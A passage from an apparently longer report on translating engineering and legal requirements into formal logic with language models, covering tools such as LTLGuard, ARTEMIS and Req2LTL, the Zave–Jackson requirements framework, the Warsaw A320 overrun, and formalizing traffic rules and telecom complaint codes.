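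Giannakopoulou and colleagues report that developers on a NASA mission at first needed help writing FRETish and understanding the finer points of its meaning. The developers became effective quite fast because their requirements followed recurring patterns. This is an impression from working with one team, not the result of an experiment. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020) also applied NASA's tools, including FRETish, to a set of problems from industry.

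### Small language models

Most requirements documents are in ordinary English. If their writers won't rewrite them, a language model could, and companies with confidential documents would prefer a small model that runs on their own computers.

In 2024, Guidotti, Pandolfo and colleagues, in *Translating Requirements in Property Specification Patterns using LLMs*, gave Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, 18 worked examples and asked it to restate 1,000 automotive requirements as property patterns. Only 464 of the results passed a syntax check. The share with the right meaning can't be higher and may be much lower, because the check didn't test meaning. In one of the paper's illustrations, a distance that must "EQUAL 20 m" in the controlled English becomes a distance of at least 20 in the pattern. The change may be deliberate, but the checker would accept it even if it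 were a mistake.

Andresel and colleagues built LTLGuard to get better formulas out of models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, without retraining them. It has four parts:

1. Retrieved examples. LTLGuard stores 137 pairs of a sentence and its formula, with the names replaced by placeholders such as `atom_1`. For each new requirement, it finds the most similar stored sentences and puts them into the prompt with their formulas.
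2. Constrained output. A language model writes a formula one token, or fragment of text, at a time. A program called SynCode blocks the tokens that the grammar of LTL doesn't allow at that point.
3. Parser feedback. If the finished formula still isn't valid, the model receives the error message and tries again.
4. A satisfiability check. A solver called BLACK searches for a run that satisfies all the formulas together. If there is none, it reports a smaller set of formulas that already conflict.

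They tested combinations of the first three parts on 70 requirements. These are the percentages of formulas that were logically equivalent to the expected one:

| Model | Model alone | Grammar in prompt, constrained output | The same, plus retrieved examples | Constrained output, examples and feedback, no grammar in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.5 | 50.0 | 75.7 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 31.4 | 27.1 | 67.1 | 64.2 |
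| Mistral-7B | 7.1 | 5.7 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Phi-3-mini-4B | 24.2 | 15.7 | 60.0 | 64.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the examples. With the grammar but no examples, every model produced more valid formulas than it did with neither, but fewer correct ones. The grammar text in the prompt seems to have interfered, since scores were even lower when the models had that text but no constraint on their output.

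The second test used 36 difficult sentences from the benchmark for NL2SPEC, the earlier tool. With Qwen2.5-14B, LTLGuard got 75.0% of them right. However, 15 of its stored examples had the same structure as 15 of the test sentences. Without those examples, the score fell to 50.0%, or 63.9% when other plausible readings also counted as correct. NL2SPEC had reached 86.1% with one model, but only after users corrected its drafts. T5, a much smaller language model that an earlier team had fine-tuned for such translation, got two of the 36 sentences right (5.5%).

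Part of the drop from 75.0% to 50.0% comes from removing ordinary leakage, because the prompt had contained something very close to the answer. But the stored examples also helped resolve ambiguity. The test sentence "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" can reasonably be read in two ways. The benchmark expects `G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c)`, where c must follow if at least one of a and b is false. Without the near-duplicate in its store, LTLGuard produced `G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c)`, where c must follow only if both are false. A run in which a always holds and b and c never do violates the expected formula but satisfies LTLGuard's.

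With the near-duplicate, LTLGuard gave the expected formula. When the team changed the formula stored with that example, for instance to require c to come strictly later, the output changed in the same way. So a stored example can settle a reading that the sentence leaves open, much as a dictionary entry settles which flag "sunlight" refers to. The example adds only a convention about how one group of engineers uses a phrase, rather than any general knowledge.

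A convention can also be wrong for a particular sentence. Most readers would take "whenever the pilot and the co-pilot do not respond, ground control takes over" to mean that ground control takes over when neither pilot responds. But they would take "whenever the left and right doors are not closed, the warning lamp lights" to mean that the lamp lights when either door is open. They read the sentences differently because they know that one pilot can fly the aircraft and that one open door is dangerous. Some systems, including GinSign, replace phrases like those about the pilots and doors with placeholders before they translate. The two sentences then have practically the same form, and a translator that receives only the placeholders cannot treat them differently.

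Leaving the words in, however, means that words that shouldn't matter can change the logic. In a small test, Qwen2.5-14B on its own translated "Every request is eventually granted" correctly, but turned "Every message is eventually delivered" into `G F delivered`, which requires deliveries to keep happening forever, whether or not anyone sends a message. With examples, constrained output and feedback, it got all six sentences of this form right. The same set-up still turned "No message is left undelivered" into `G(delivered)`, which requires the message to be delivered at every moment from the start.

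The satisfiability check applies to a whole set of requirements. Andresel and colleagues tried it on three that can't all be true: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. LTLGuard produced

`G(request → F granted) ∧ G(¬granted) ∧ F request`

and BLACK correctly reported a conflict. They then reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", and the model mistranslated it as `G(¬request)`, meaning that nobody ever makes a request. BLACK reported a conflict again, this time between `G(¬request)` and `F request`, which would lead an engineer straight to the translation error.

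The check caught this error only because another requirement was that a request occur. Without that requirement, `G(¬request)` would have been consistent with the others, since a system that never receives a request never has to grant one. For two other rewordings, one version of LTLGuard joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". BLACK can't find the conflict between formulas joined this way, because a run has to satisfy only one of them.

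### Larger models that write restricted English

Mendoza and colleagues combined restricted English with larger models in a system called ARTEMIS. The language model splits a requirement into parts and writes several candidate versions of each part, either in FRETish or in a restricted English based on the patterns of Dwyer and colleagues. Fixed rules then turn combinations of these candidates into LTL formulas.

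Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS and its competitors on 218 real requirements from five collections, covering a medical ventilator, robots for the nuclear industry, aircraft control and other systems. They ran each method with two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each method produced ten candidates per requirement and succeeded if at least one was equivalent to a formula that experts considered plausible. ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best competitor when using Gemini and 1.43 times as often when using GPT-4.1.

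One competing method received the same templates, but as LTL formulas instead of restricted English. ARTEMIS also outperformed this version overall. This suggests that the models interpreted the sentences more accurately than they wrote temporal logic, so some errors that look like misunderstood requirements are only errors in notation.

ARTEMIS's absolute success rates are less impressive. On 101 requirements that one competing method couldn't handle, it found a plausible formula for 61% with Gemini and 27% with GPT-4.1, even with ten candidates per requirement. In a further test with Gemini, it produced up to 1,000 candidates per requirement and still found no plausible formula for 14% of the requirements. Restricted English could express these requirements, since experts had already written a plausible version of each one in it.

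Real requirements can be so ambiguous that the experts accepted as many as 64 different formulas for one of the ventilator requirements. To choose among candidates, ARTEMIS displays a short run and asks the user whether the requirement allows it. It picks a run that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so either answer eliminates about half. No requirement needed more than 11 questions, while an older tool needed up to 93. In the test, though, a program answered the questions by consulting an expert's formula. A real engineer would be slower and sometimes answer wrongly.

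### Newer models on unrestricted requirements

The tests by Newcomb and Ochoa show which structures cause trouble for off-the-shelf models in unrestricted English. They took 15 requirements from seven real documents, ran each of six models five times on each requirement in separate sessions, and judged the formulas by hand. The weakest model, GPT 5-mini, succeeded on 63% of single attempts.

Newcomb and Ochoa had rated the difficulty of each requirement beforehand, but their ratings matched the results poorly. Every model always succeeded on one of the "hard" requirements, in which the system retries a failed connection until one of several things happens. The sentence is complicated, but its parts correspond closely to "if" and "until". The worst results came from the shorter requirement that allows manual override except during EMCON and HERO conditions. They had rated it "medium", yet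 only 17% of attempts succeeded, and four of the six models failed all five attempts.

A typical wrong answer was `G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)`, which means that whenever an automatic mode is active and neither EMCON nor HERO is, override is permitted in the next step. This covers the permission but omits the exception. When HERO is active, the "if" part is false, so a system can permit override and still satisfy the formula. Ruling that out requires something like `G(p → (¬e ∧ ¬h))`.

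Knowing what the acronyms mean could have helped here. HERO is a military term for the hazard that radio waves can set off explosives, and anyone who knows this will see that the exception is the important part of the sentence. The term almost certainly appeared in the models' training data, yet they still left the exception out. Bar-Hillel doubted that a machine would use its knowledge in the same circumstances as a person would, and this omission looks like an example.

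Another requirement allows the person who started a call to talk and everyone else only to listen. Only 27% of attempts succeeded. The failed formulas usually covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, and Newcomb and Ochoa counted 32 such omissions. In another 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement.

### Language skill and subject knowledge

In most of these failures, the models made mistakes of language and logic. They dropped half of a sentence, reversed an "if" or misplaced a "not". The remedies that worked also dealt with language, since LTLGuard's stored examples have placeholders instead of subject matter, and FRETish has the same fields for a ventilator as for an autopilot.

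Subject knowledge matters when the grammar permits several readings and only one makes sense, as with the pilots and the doors. It can also matter for a single technical word. In one of the aircraft requirements that Mendoza and colleagues used, exceeding a sensor limit "shall latch an autopilot pullup". They consider it ambiguous when the pull-up must begin and how long it must last, and one of the readings they accept as plausible requires it only at the next step. But to a control engineer, a latched signal usually stays on until something resets it. The choice of temporal operators therefore depends on the technical meaning of "latch", which the rules of English don't supply but one line in a project's glossary could.

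A narrow system is enough for this step if writers accept restricted English. FRET does the whole translation by looking up stored formulas, without a language model. The writer's knowledge of the system replaces the translator's, which counts against the middle claim.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary English. LTLGuard's models are small but trained on broad collections of text, so they aren't narrow in the sense that matters for the strong claim. The fine-tuned T5 is closer to a narrow translator, and it did very badly. But it is tiny and several years old, so its score doesn't show how well a modern model trained only on requirements would do.

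Restricted English is also much easier to adopt for a new project than for an existing document, because someone has to rewrite each old sentence. That means deciding what its author meant by phrases like "followed by", possibly years after the author left the project.

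## Supplying the facts about the environment that a requirement leaves out

Once a translator has settled the names and structure of the BeiDou requirement, it is an exact formula about variables in a computer's memory. But the satellite's operators want the craft to keep navigating when it loses a signal from space. The formula helps them only if `flagBD` becomes false when the signal fails and the star tracker takes over when `flagSTS` becomes true. The requirement states neither fact, and no choice of LTL operators can supply them.

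### Requirements, specifications and domain knowledge

In the 1990s, the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how facts about the environment connect a customer's wishes to a program. Zave describes their 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", as the mature version of their framework. She writes that for requirements the environment "is the only thing", not just the most important thing.

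The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, takes its definitions from that paper. The environment is the part of the real world that matters to the project, and the machine is the computer-based device that the project will build. Zave and Jackson then separate three kinds of statement:

- A requirement, R, describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine.
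- Domain knowledge, K, describes what is true of the environment whatever the machine does.
- A specification, S, describes what the machine must do, in terms that a programmer can implement directly.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that S may mention only events and states that the machine and the environment share, such as a button press or a sensor reading. The three fit together when

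K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on the right can be proved from those on the left alone. Jackson writes E, for environment, in place of K. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the formula as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" in *A reference model for requirements engineering*.

Jackson insists that K and S must entail R. If an engineer merely asserted that R is true when K and S are true, that would be another claim about the environment, and it could be false. A proof of R can use only K and S as premises, so K has to include everything the engineer assumes about the world.

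They use "specification" more narrowly than this report has used "formal specification" so far. Engineers can write all three of R, K and S in a formal language that a machine can work with. The satellite formula is closest to an S, because its only variables are ones that the computer reads and sets.

Jackson's main example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor a passenger requested. The computer can't observe the car, but it can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Two facts in K make the job possible. The sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car moves another 8 inches after the motor stops. So S can be "when the sensor at the requested floor turns on, switch the motor off". The car is then 8.25 inches too low, rises 8 inches, and stops 0.25 inches below the floor.

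K can also determine how fast the machine has to react. Suppose the customer accepts any stop within a quarter of an inch above or below the floor, and the car rises at 40 inches per second. The car crosses that half-inch range in one eightieth of a second, so the computer can be at most that late. An engineer who knows the lift can therefore calculate what "immediately" means, which a translator with only the sentence would have to guess.

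The programmer doesn't need these environmental facts, because in Jackson's account a finished specification S lets the implementer build the machine "without further environment knowledge". A proof-only AI that checks the program against S doesn't need them either. But whoever gets from the requirement R to S does, and translating R on its own can hide the fact that they are missing. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. No program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because no sensor shows who pressed the button or who left. Yet the requirement is easy to formalize, and a translator could write a perfect formula for it without noticing that it can't be met.

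### A valid proof from a false assumption

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) credits Jackson with a second example, which shows what happens when K is wrong. Thrust reversers redirect an aircraft's engine thrust to slow it down after landing. Engaging them in the air is especially dangerous, so the requirement permits reverse thrust while the aircraft is moving on the runway and forbids it otherwise. The control software can't sense whether the aircraft is moving on the runway, but it can sense pulses that come from the wheels when they turn.

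Let m mean that the aircraft is moving on the runway, w that its wheels are turning, p that the wheel pulses are on, and r that reverse thrust is available. The argument is then:

- Domain knowledge D1: `G(p ↔ w)`. The pulses are on exactly when the wheels are turning.
- Domain knowledge D2: `G(w ↔ m)`. The wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- Specification S: `G(r ↔ p)`. Reverse thrust is available exactly when the pulses are on.
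- Requirement R: `G(r ↔ m)`. Reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

At any moment, r has the same truth value as p (by S), p has the same truth value as w (by D1), and w has the same truth value as m (by D2), so r and m always have the same truth value.

Writing R this way already took some knowledge of aircraft. The literal meaning of the English is only that reverse thrust is never available off the runway, which is `G(r → m)`. An aircraft whose reversers never work would satisfy that formula. R is stronger because it also reflects a pilot's need for reverse thrust just after landing.

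The four situations below all satisfy S and D1:

| Situation | m | w | p | r | D2 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal landing | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| Normal flight | false | false | false | false | true | true |
| Wheels slide on water without turning | true | false | false | false | false | false |
| Wheels turn in flight | false | true | true | true | false | false |

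The third row describes aquaplaning, in which a layer of water separates the tyres from the runway. The software does what S requires, but the pilot has no reverse thrust. For the fourth row, Easterbrook suggests mice that stow away in the wheel compartment and exercise on the wheels.

The proof is still valid in both cases, but it establishes R only for situations in which K is true, and here K is false. A prover can't detect this, because it takes D2 as a premise and can't check it against real runways. At most it can detect contradictions among the premises, which must be consistent in the form of satisfaction argument given in van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*. A solver would report a conflict with D2 if an engineer added the statement that an aircraft sometimes slides without its wheels turning, but that engineer would already know about the problem.

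Automatic tools are more helpful if the engineer leaves D2 out. The proof then fails, and a solver can list the situations that break it. Of the 16 combinations of truth values for m, w, p and r, exactly two satisfy S and D1 but violate R, and these are the last two rows of the table. The solver can therefore find both gaps in the argument without any information about aircraft, but it can't determine whether either situation ever happens. That requires somebody who knows about the environment, including the effects of water or mice.

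### What happened at Warsaw

Easterbrook and van Lamsweerde both connect the example with Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Two of the 70 people on board died. Easterbrook says a major factor was that the reversers and spoilers failed to deploy at first touchdown. Van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from the false assumption about turning wheels.

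The real aircraft followed a different rule. According to the official Polish accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) put online, the reversers deployed only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers, wing panels that help slow the aircraft, deployed only if that same condition was met or the wheel speed was above 72 knots on both sides.

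The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and came in about 20 knots faster than the recommended landing speed. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left one touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and the reversers and spoilers did not start to work until then. The wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

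So the assumption that failed for the reversers was `G(c ↔ m)`, where c means that enough weight rests on both main landing gears. For nine seconds, the aircraft was moving along the runway on only one main gear, so c was false. The argument has the same form as the textbook one and fails in the same way, but here aquaplaning made the braking less effective afterwards and didn't delay the reversers.

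The logic wasn't the only cause of the accident. In the analysis reprinted in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the investigators criticize the crew for landing with a tailwind above the aircraft's limit, not checking whether the runway was long enough at that speed, and not breaking off the landing. Peter Ladkin, the computer scientist who annotated the extracts, notes that the investigators calculated a required landing distance longer than the runway.

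The difference between the textbook and the aircraft matters for where K should come from. A language model that has read a lot about requirements engineering may well have learned the textbook's version, with the wheels, which is wrong for the A320's reversers. The right version is in the aircraft's documentation. But the documentation gives only the rule, while general knowledge of landings might lead someone to ask about an aircraft that touches down on one side first.

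Even m is not entirely clear, since someone could deny that an aircraft with one landing gear down is "moving on the runway". Jackson's remedy is a designation, an informal rule for recognizing what a formal term stands for. For Mother(x, y), he prefers "x is the genetic mother of y" to "x is the mother of y", which leaves unclear whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count. He accepts that no designation is perfect, but each must be good enough for the world in which the system will operate.

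Careless designations can be dangerous. Jackson mentions that in 1979 a control panel at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. A dictionary entry that linked "the valve is shut" to such a signal would look like a definition but would be partly a claim about the plant.

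### Timing that engineers leave unstated

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, show how often a translator runs into such gaps. In their system, Req2LTL, a language model breaks each requirement into a tree of scopes, relations and basic conditions, and fixed rules then convert the tree into LTL. They tested it on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one for finding the Sun and one for propulsion. With GPT-4o, Req2LTL translated 88.4% correctly, compared with 43.8% when they asked the same model directly for a formula. They attributed the 13 remaining errors to vague wording or missing context.

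In their published example, the control system should "as soon as possible" start adjusting its heading after it receives a waypoint command, and ultimately bring the deviation below 2 degrees. Req2LTL produced

`G(WaypointCmd → (F HeadingFun ∧ F DevAngleLow))`

which lets the system wait for any length of time before it starts to turn. The engineers wanted `X HeadingFun`, meaning that the adjustment starts in the next step. Ma and colleagues say the model couldn't have known this without understanding the domain.

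Another of their requirements has no timing word. It says that in a certain navigation mode, the output "will be set" to one of four kinds of calculation. GPT-4o on its own required this to happen at once. The reference formula uses F ("eventually"), because the system may need some time to determine which calculation is appropriate. This is the opposite of the earlier case, where the text suggested urgency and "eventually" was wrong. A translator could learn a rule for each phrase, but the correct timing for "will be set" depends on how the navigation software works, so a rule based on the phrase alone would presumably fail in the next document.

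Ma and colleagues conclude that many industrial specifications rely on "shared engineering knowledge", and that automatic translation alone can't fully resolve the ambiguity. Using a diagram of the tree, engineers corrected all 13 formulas within ten minutes, and for the heading requirement they only had to replace one F with X. This is evidence against the middle claim, since the missing knowledge came from outside the translator. But it's weaker than it seems, because the engineers apparently knew which 13 formulas to look at.

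The 88.4% probably also understates the problem. Ma and colleagues excluded requirements with no temporal constraint and those with numerical time limits, because they considered both inexpressible in LTL. The test also didn't cover K. The reference formulas contain no statements about whether a sensor reading matches the world, so a system could score 100% and still give the prover a specification with a Warsaw-type gap.

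### Describing the domain before the requirements

One response is to write K down first. The computer scientist Dines Bjørner has long argued that engineers should describe the domain before they write requirements, for the same reason that they write requirements before they design software. His slides *A Discussion of Possibilities and Problems* (2012) illustrate this order with a 1981–1984 project to build a compiler for the programming language Ada. The team first described Ada formally, then worked out the requirements for the compiler, and then designed it. Each step was supposed to come with a proof of correctness.

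If every project did this, a narrow translator could look up the facts it needs. But Ada is an unusually favourable domain because its designers decided what was true of it, so a description can in principle be complete. The same reasoning doesn't apply to physical facts, such as how water behaves under a tyre.

Much of what engineers know about a domain also isn't written down. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 75 papers and describes this knowledge as often tacit, meaning it exists in experts' heads and in the way organizations work. It lists acquiring, formalizing and updating the knowledge as recurring challenges. Bjørner's order usefully makes somebody do this work early, but it doesn't narrow the range of knowledge needed.

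### Exceptions without a natural end

The best argument for the strong claim is that K may never be finished. Jackson writes that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases. In AI research this is known as the qualification problem, a term that goes back to John McCarthy, one of the field's founders. An engineer who learns about aquaplaning could repair D2 like this:

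`G((¬a1 ∧ ¬a2 ∧ … ∧ ¬an) → (w ↔ m))`

Here a1 means that the aircraft is aquaplaning, a2 that its brakes have locked the wheels, a3 that there are mice in the wheel compartment, and so on. The formula is true only if the list is complete, and the engineer has no way to know when it is. Each exception also weakens the conclusion, because R follows only for landings on which none of the listed exceptions occurs. The engineer could replace the list with one symbol, `normal`, but then somebody has to decide what counts as a normal landing.

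Some exceptions come from subjects that seem unrelated to the requirement. Van Lamsweerde describes a car that releases its handbrake when the driver wants to start. The controller can't sense what the driver wants, so it relies on the assumptions that the driver wants to start exactly when he or she presses the accelerator, and that the engine speeds up exactly when someone presses the accelerator. A domain model of handbrakes would probably leave out air conditioning, but on a hot day the air conditioner starts, the engine speeds up, and the car releases its handbrake although the driver doesn't want to start.

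Van Lamsweerde recommends obstacle analysis for finding such cases. The engineer negates an assumption and looks for conditions that would make the negation true. The negation of the accelerator assumption includes the case where the engine speeds up with nobody touching the pedal, so the engineer asks what could cause that. The search continues until the causes are specific enough for experts to judge how likely and how serious they are. There is a formal calculus for this search. A program could use it to find the air conditioner by itself if the written K included the fact that air conditioners make engines speed up, but otherwise someone has to think of that cause.

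General knowledge seems suited to supplying the facts that a requirement leaves out, but it has limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration's page *Boeing 767-300ER* discusses the loss of a Lauda Air aircraft after a thrust reverser deployed in flight. Engineers had tested whether a pilot could control an aircraft in that situation, but only at low speed with the engines idling. On the 767, the position of the engines meant that at high speed and high power the reversed exhaust went over the top of the wing. Nobody knew how bad this was until after the accident.

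Reading could not have supplied that fact, because nobody had written it down. A broadly trained system might have worked it out from aerodynamics, but the engineers could have done the same and didn't. The endless list of exceptions therefore shows that a bounded domain model will be incomplete, but a general world model might also be incomplete. The strong claim is supported only if a general system finds many more of the exceptions that matter than a bounded model does.

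### How engineers close the list

Engineers write specifications without a complete list of circumstances. Easterbrook accepts that an analyst can never be sure of having thought of everything. The analyst's task is to assess the risk of each circumstance and decide whether the specification should handle it. The mice, for example, are possible, but the risk is too small to justify redesigning an aircraft.

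Engineers can also limit where people may use the system. Easterbrook's example is a door that opens for a password, on the assumption that authorized people remember their passwords and keep them secret. This may be true in an office but not in a care home where residents share passwords, so the designers can state that the system is for offices. Van Lamsweerde mentions the hypothesis that nobody uses the handbrake below −50°. If the designers state this as a limit, K doesn't have to cover what happens at −60°.

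Aviation limits some lists of conditions by convention. Operating manuals usually give landing distances for a dry runway and a few other conditions, which the Flight Safety Foundation lists as wet, two depths of standing water, two depths of slush, compacted snow, and ice. Real runways vary more than these eight entries do, so part of the difficulty passes to the pilot, who has to decide which entry fits. For example, the smaller depth of standing water is 6.3 millimetres, and the Warsaw investigators described an uneven layer of water up to several millimetres deep.

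Another method is to stop relying on the doubtful assumption. The US airworthiness rule 14 CFR 25.125 effectively prevents manufacturers from counting on reverse thrust when they determine an aircraft's landing distance, so determining that distance doesn't require a list of all the reasons the reversers might fail to deploy.

The formal vocabulary also helps somewhat. D2 may fail for endless reasons, but it can fail in only two ways: the wheels are still while the aircraft is moving on the runway, or they are turning while it isn't. Engineers can protect against both without identifying any cause, for example by adding a different kind of sensor. They still have to weigh the two failures against each other. Either of two signs of landing was enough to let the A320's spoilers open, which made the spoilers less likely to stay shut on the runway but more likely to open in the air. To choose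 well, engineers have to estimate how often each failure happens, and that estimate depends on the causes.

A bounded domain model can therefore be good enough for systems that operate within stated limits, and most safety engineering depends on this. This counts against the strong claim. But, as with the satellite dictionary, people use general knowledge when they write the model, because those who set the limits know about rain, hot days and careless users.

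A language model could help at this stage by suggesting exceptions for engineers to judge, without writing any of the specification. A silly suggestion would waste a few minutes, and an omission would leave the engineers no worse off than before unless they had stopped looking for exceptions themselves. This use fits the case for proof-only AI better than having the model translate the requirements, because a person must accept anything the model writes before it becomes a premise.

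The famous examples can't show how useful such suggestions are, because textbooks have repeated them for decades and any recent model can probably explain why turning wheels are an unreliable sign that a plane has landed. A fair test would use systems whose hidden exceptions came to light only after the model's training ended. The model would be given the domain description as it stood before the failure, and the test would count the real exceptions it proposes and the false alarms engineers have to read through to find them.

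## Formalizing requirements about people, harm and social rules

The facts that engineers leave out of requirements for lifts and aircraft don't depend on anyone's opinion. A sensor can usually detect whether a wheel is turning, for example. But many requirements contain words such as "harm", "consent", "reasonable" and "safe distance", and no sensor can detect whether these apply.

Suppose a radar measures 20 metres between two cars. Whether that distance is safe depends on the speed, the road surface and the brakes, which other sensors could measure. It also depends on how much risk drivers may impose on each other, which no sensor can measure. Or suppose a customer tells a phone company "fine, close my complaint" after an employee has claimed that nothing more can be done. Two people could listen to the recording, agree on every word, and still disagree about whether the customer consented.

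Engineering terms can have doubtful cases too, such as whether an aircraft with one landing gear down is "moving on the runway". Engineers can settle that case by picking a definition that suits their purpose, but someone who formalizes a law usually has no authority to do that.

### One rule about a solid white line

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, took 20 rules about solid white road lines from German court decisions and had GPT-4.1 translate them into Prolog, a programming language in which each rule gives a conclusion followed by the conditions for it.

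The first rule forbids drivers on a road with a solid white line to use the oncoming lane when overtaking. In the team's own method, the model first works out who is doing what, then describes the scene in ordinary language, and only then writes code. With shortened variable names, it produced:

```
prohibited(overtake(D, V)) :-
    driving_on(D, L1), driving_on(V, L1),
    adjacent(L1, L2), oncoming_lane(L2, L1),
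    separated_by_line(L1, W, L2), solid_white(W),
    do_by(overtake(D, V), use_lane(D, L2)).
```

Driver D may not overtake vehicle V if both are driving in lane L1, the next lane L2 carries oncoming traffic, a solid white line W separates the two lanes, and D overtakes by using L2. Zin and colleagues rated this translation highly, but it still contains several decisions that the original sentence doesn't settle:

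- The code puts the line between two lanes of opposing traffic. The sentence mentions only a road with a solid white line, which could also be the line along the edge. Another of the 20 rules lets drivers cross an edge line.
- The code requires the other vehicle to be driving in the same lane. If that vehicle has stopped to wait for a gap before turning left, somebody has to decide whether it still counts as "driving" there. A separate rule forbids crossing the line to get past such a vehicle, so a strict reading of `driving_on` would miss a case that the courts have decided.
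- The code has no exceptions. According to another rule, drivers may cross the line "only in exceptional cases", but it doesn't list them. A formalizer can ignore them, which makes the ban absolute, or add a condition such as `not exceptional`, which leaves somebody else to decide what is exceptional.
- The code describes a single moment. If a driver is already overtaking when the line begins, the courts require him to break off if he could only finish in the other lane. Prolog has no built-in operators for time, so a formalizer has to add some way of representing an action in progress.

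Other rules need a number. One lets drivers overtake if they don't touch the line and keep a "sufficient distance" from other road users. Zin and colleagues report that the model often translated such phrases into a predicate like `safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)` without defining what distance is safe. This is faithful to the text, but a car can't use it. A formalizer who writes "1.5 metres" instead makes the rule usable but adds a number that isn't in the law.

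The team's method got 15 of the 20 rules right. Given 19 worked examples instead of step-by-step instructions, the model got 12 right from ordinary English and 11 from a more regimented English. A difference of three or four rules is too small to prove much about the methods. In one error, the model wrote "and" instead of "or" in a rule about lanes for traffic that goes straight on or turns left. All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow for them to finish without crossing the line.

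The model's background knowledge was useful but not always accurate. Before writing the code above, it listed as a fact that a solid white line separates opposing flows of traffic. This is true in the first rule's situation, but the second rule is about a solid line between two lanes going the same way. Copying this claim into a shared domain model would make the formal version of the second rule wrong.

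The test was also easier than translating a statute, because judges had already done much of the interpretation. For example, they had decided that a driver may not cross the line to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence. Anyone writing a traffic dictionary would be unlikely to include that rule in advance, which gives the strong claim some support. But once a court has decided the question, a bounded domain model can include the answer.

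### Permissions, exceptions and assumptions

A legal formula has to distinguish what people must, may and must not do. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic that marks these as [O] for obligation, [P] for permission and [F] for prohibition, and in which one rule can override another. The paper tests language models on complaint-handling rules from Australia's telecommunications consumer protection code.

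One clause lets a company close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. In one faulty translation, a model wrote four permissions, the first of which was:

`complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)`

But it left out the general ban to which these are exceptions:

`complaint(X) ⇒ [O] ¬closeComplaint(X)`

Without the ban, a company could close every complaint as soon as it arrived without breaking any rule. Models made the same kind of mistake with the manual override requirement, keeping the permission but omitting the restriction.

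With an early prompt, a model also wrote [O] instead of [P] in the first formula, which would oblige the company to close a complaint as soon as the customer agreed that it could. Horner and colleagues report that this error disappeared with later prompts. In the final comparison, the models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly.

The models still made other errors. A version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on other parts of the code produced 45 rules, 36 of which matched one of the experts' 52 rules in both conditions and conclusion. This score slightly understates the models' accuracy, because the text justified some of the rules that they added and the experts had left out.

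*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that language models evaluating legal rules also often fail on longer chains of exceptions, such as "A holds unless B applies, unless C overrides B." *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) found that automatic translations of the EU's data protection law worked when the law had explicit trigger conditions. Without them, the translations tended to permit too much. Some allowed competing interests to be weighed where the law doesn't, and others merged legal roles that the law keeps separate.

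Contracts leave out smaller steps that readers supply without noticing. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clause that lets the recipient of confidential information use it only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Many readers would conclude that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, but this follows only if we also assume that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

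Wang and colleagues relabelled an existing set of such questions by strict logic. The most common change, made in 71 cases, was from "follows" to "neither follows nor conflicts". They then told five models to translate clauses into logic and write down any assumptions, and used a solver to determine what followed. The solver gave the right answer 74.5% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6's formulas, and between 42% and 60% of the time with those of the other four models. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 48%.

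They conclude that nobody has a clear rule for which unstated assumptions a translator may add. Very little follows from a contract without such assumptions, but a proof is worthless if the translator adds whatever it needs to reach the expected conclusion.

### Missing knowledge and unsettled meaning

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, found examples of two different reasons why translators can disagree about a legal text. They asked nine models to formalize ten provisions of EU law as trees of conditions joined by logical operators such as "and" and "or". Another model run matched conditions across the trees, and a solver then searched for combinations of facts on which two trees gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs of trees that overlapped enough to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case.

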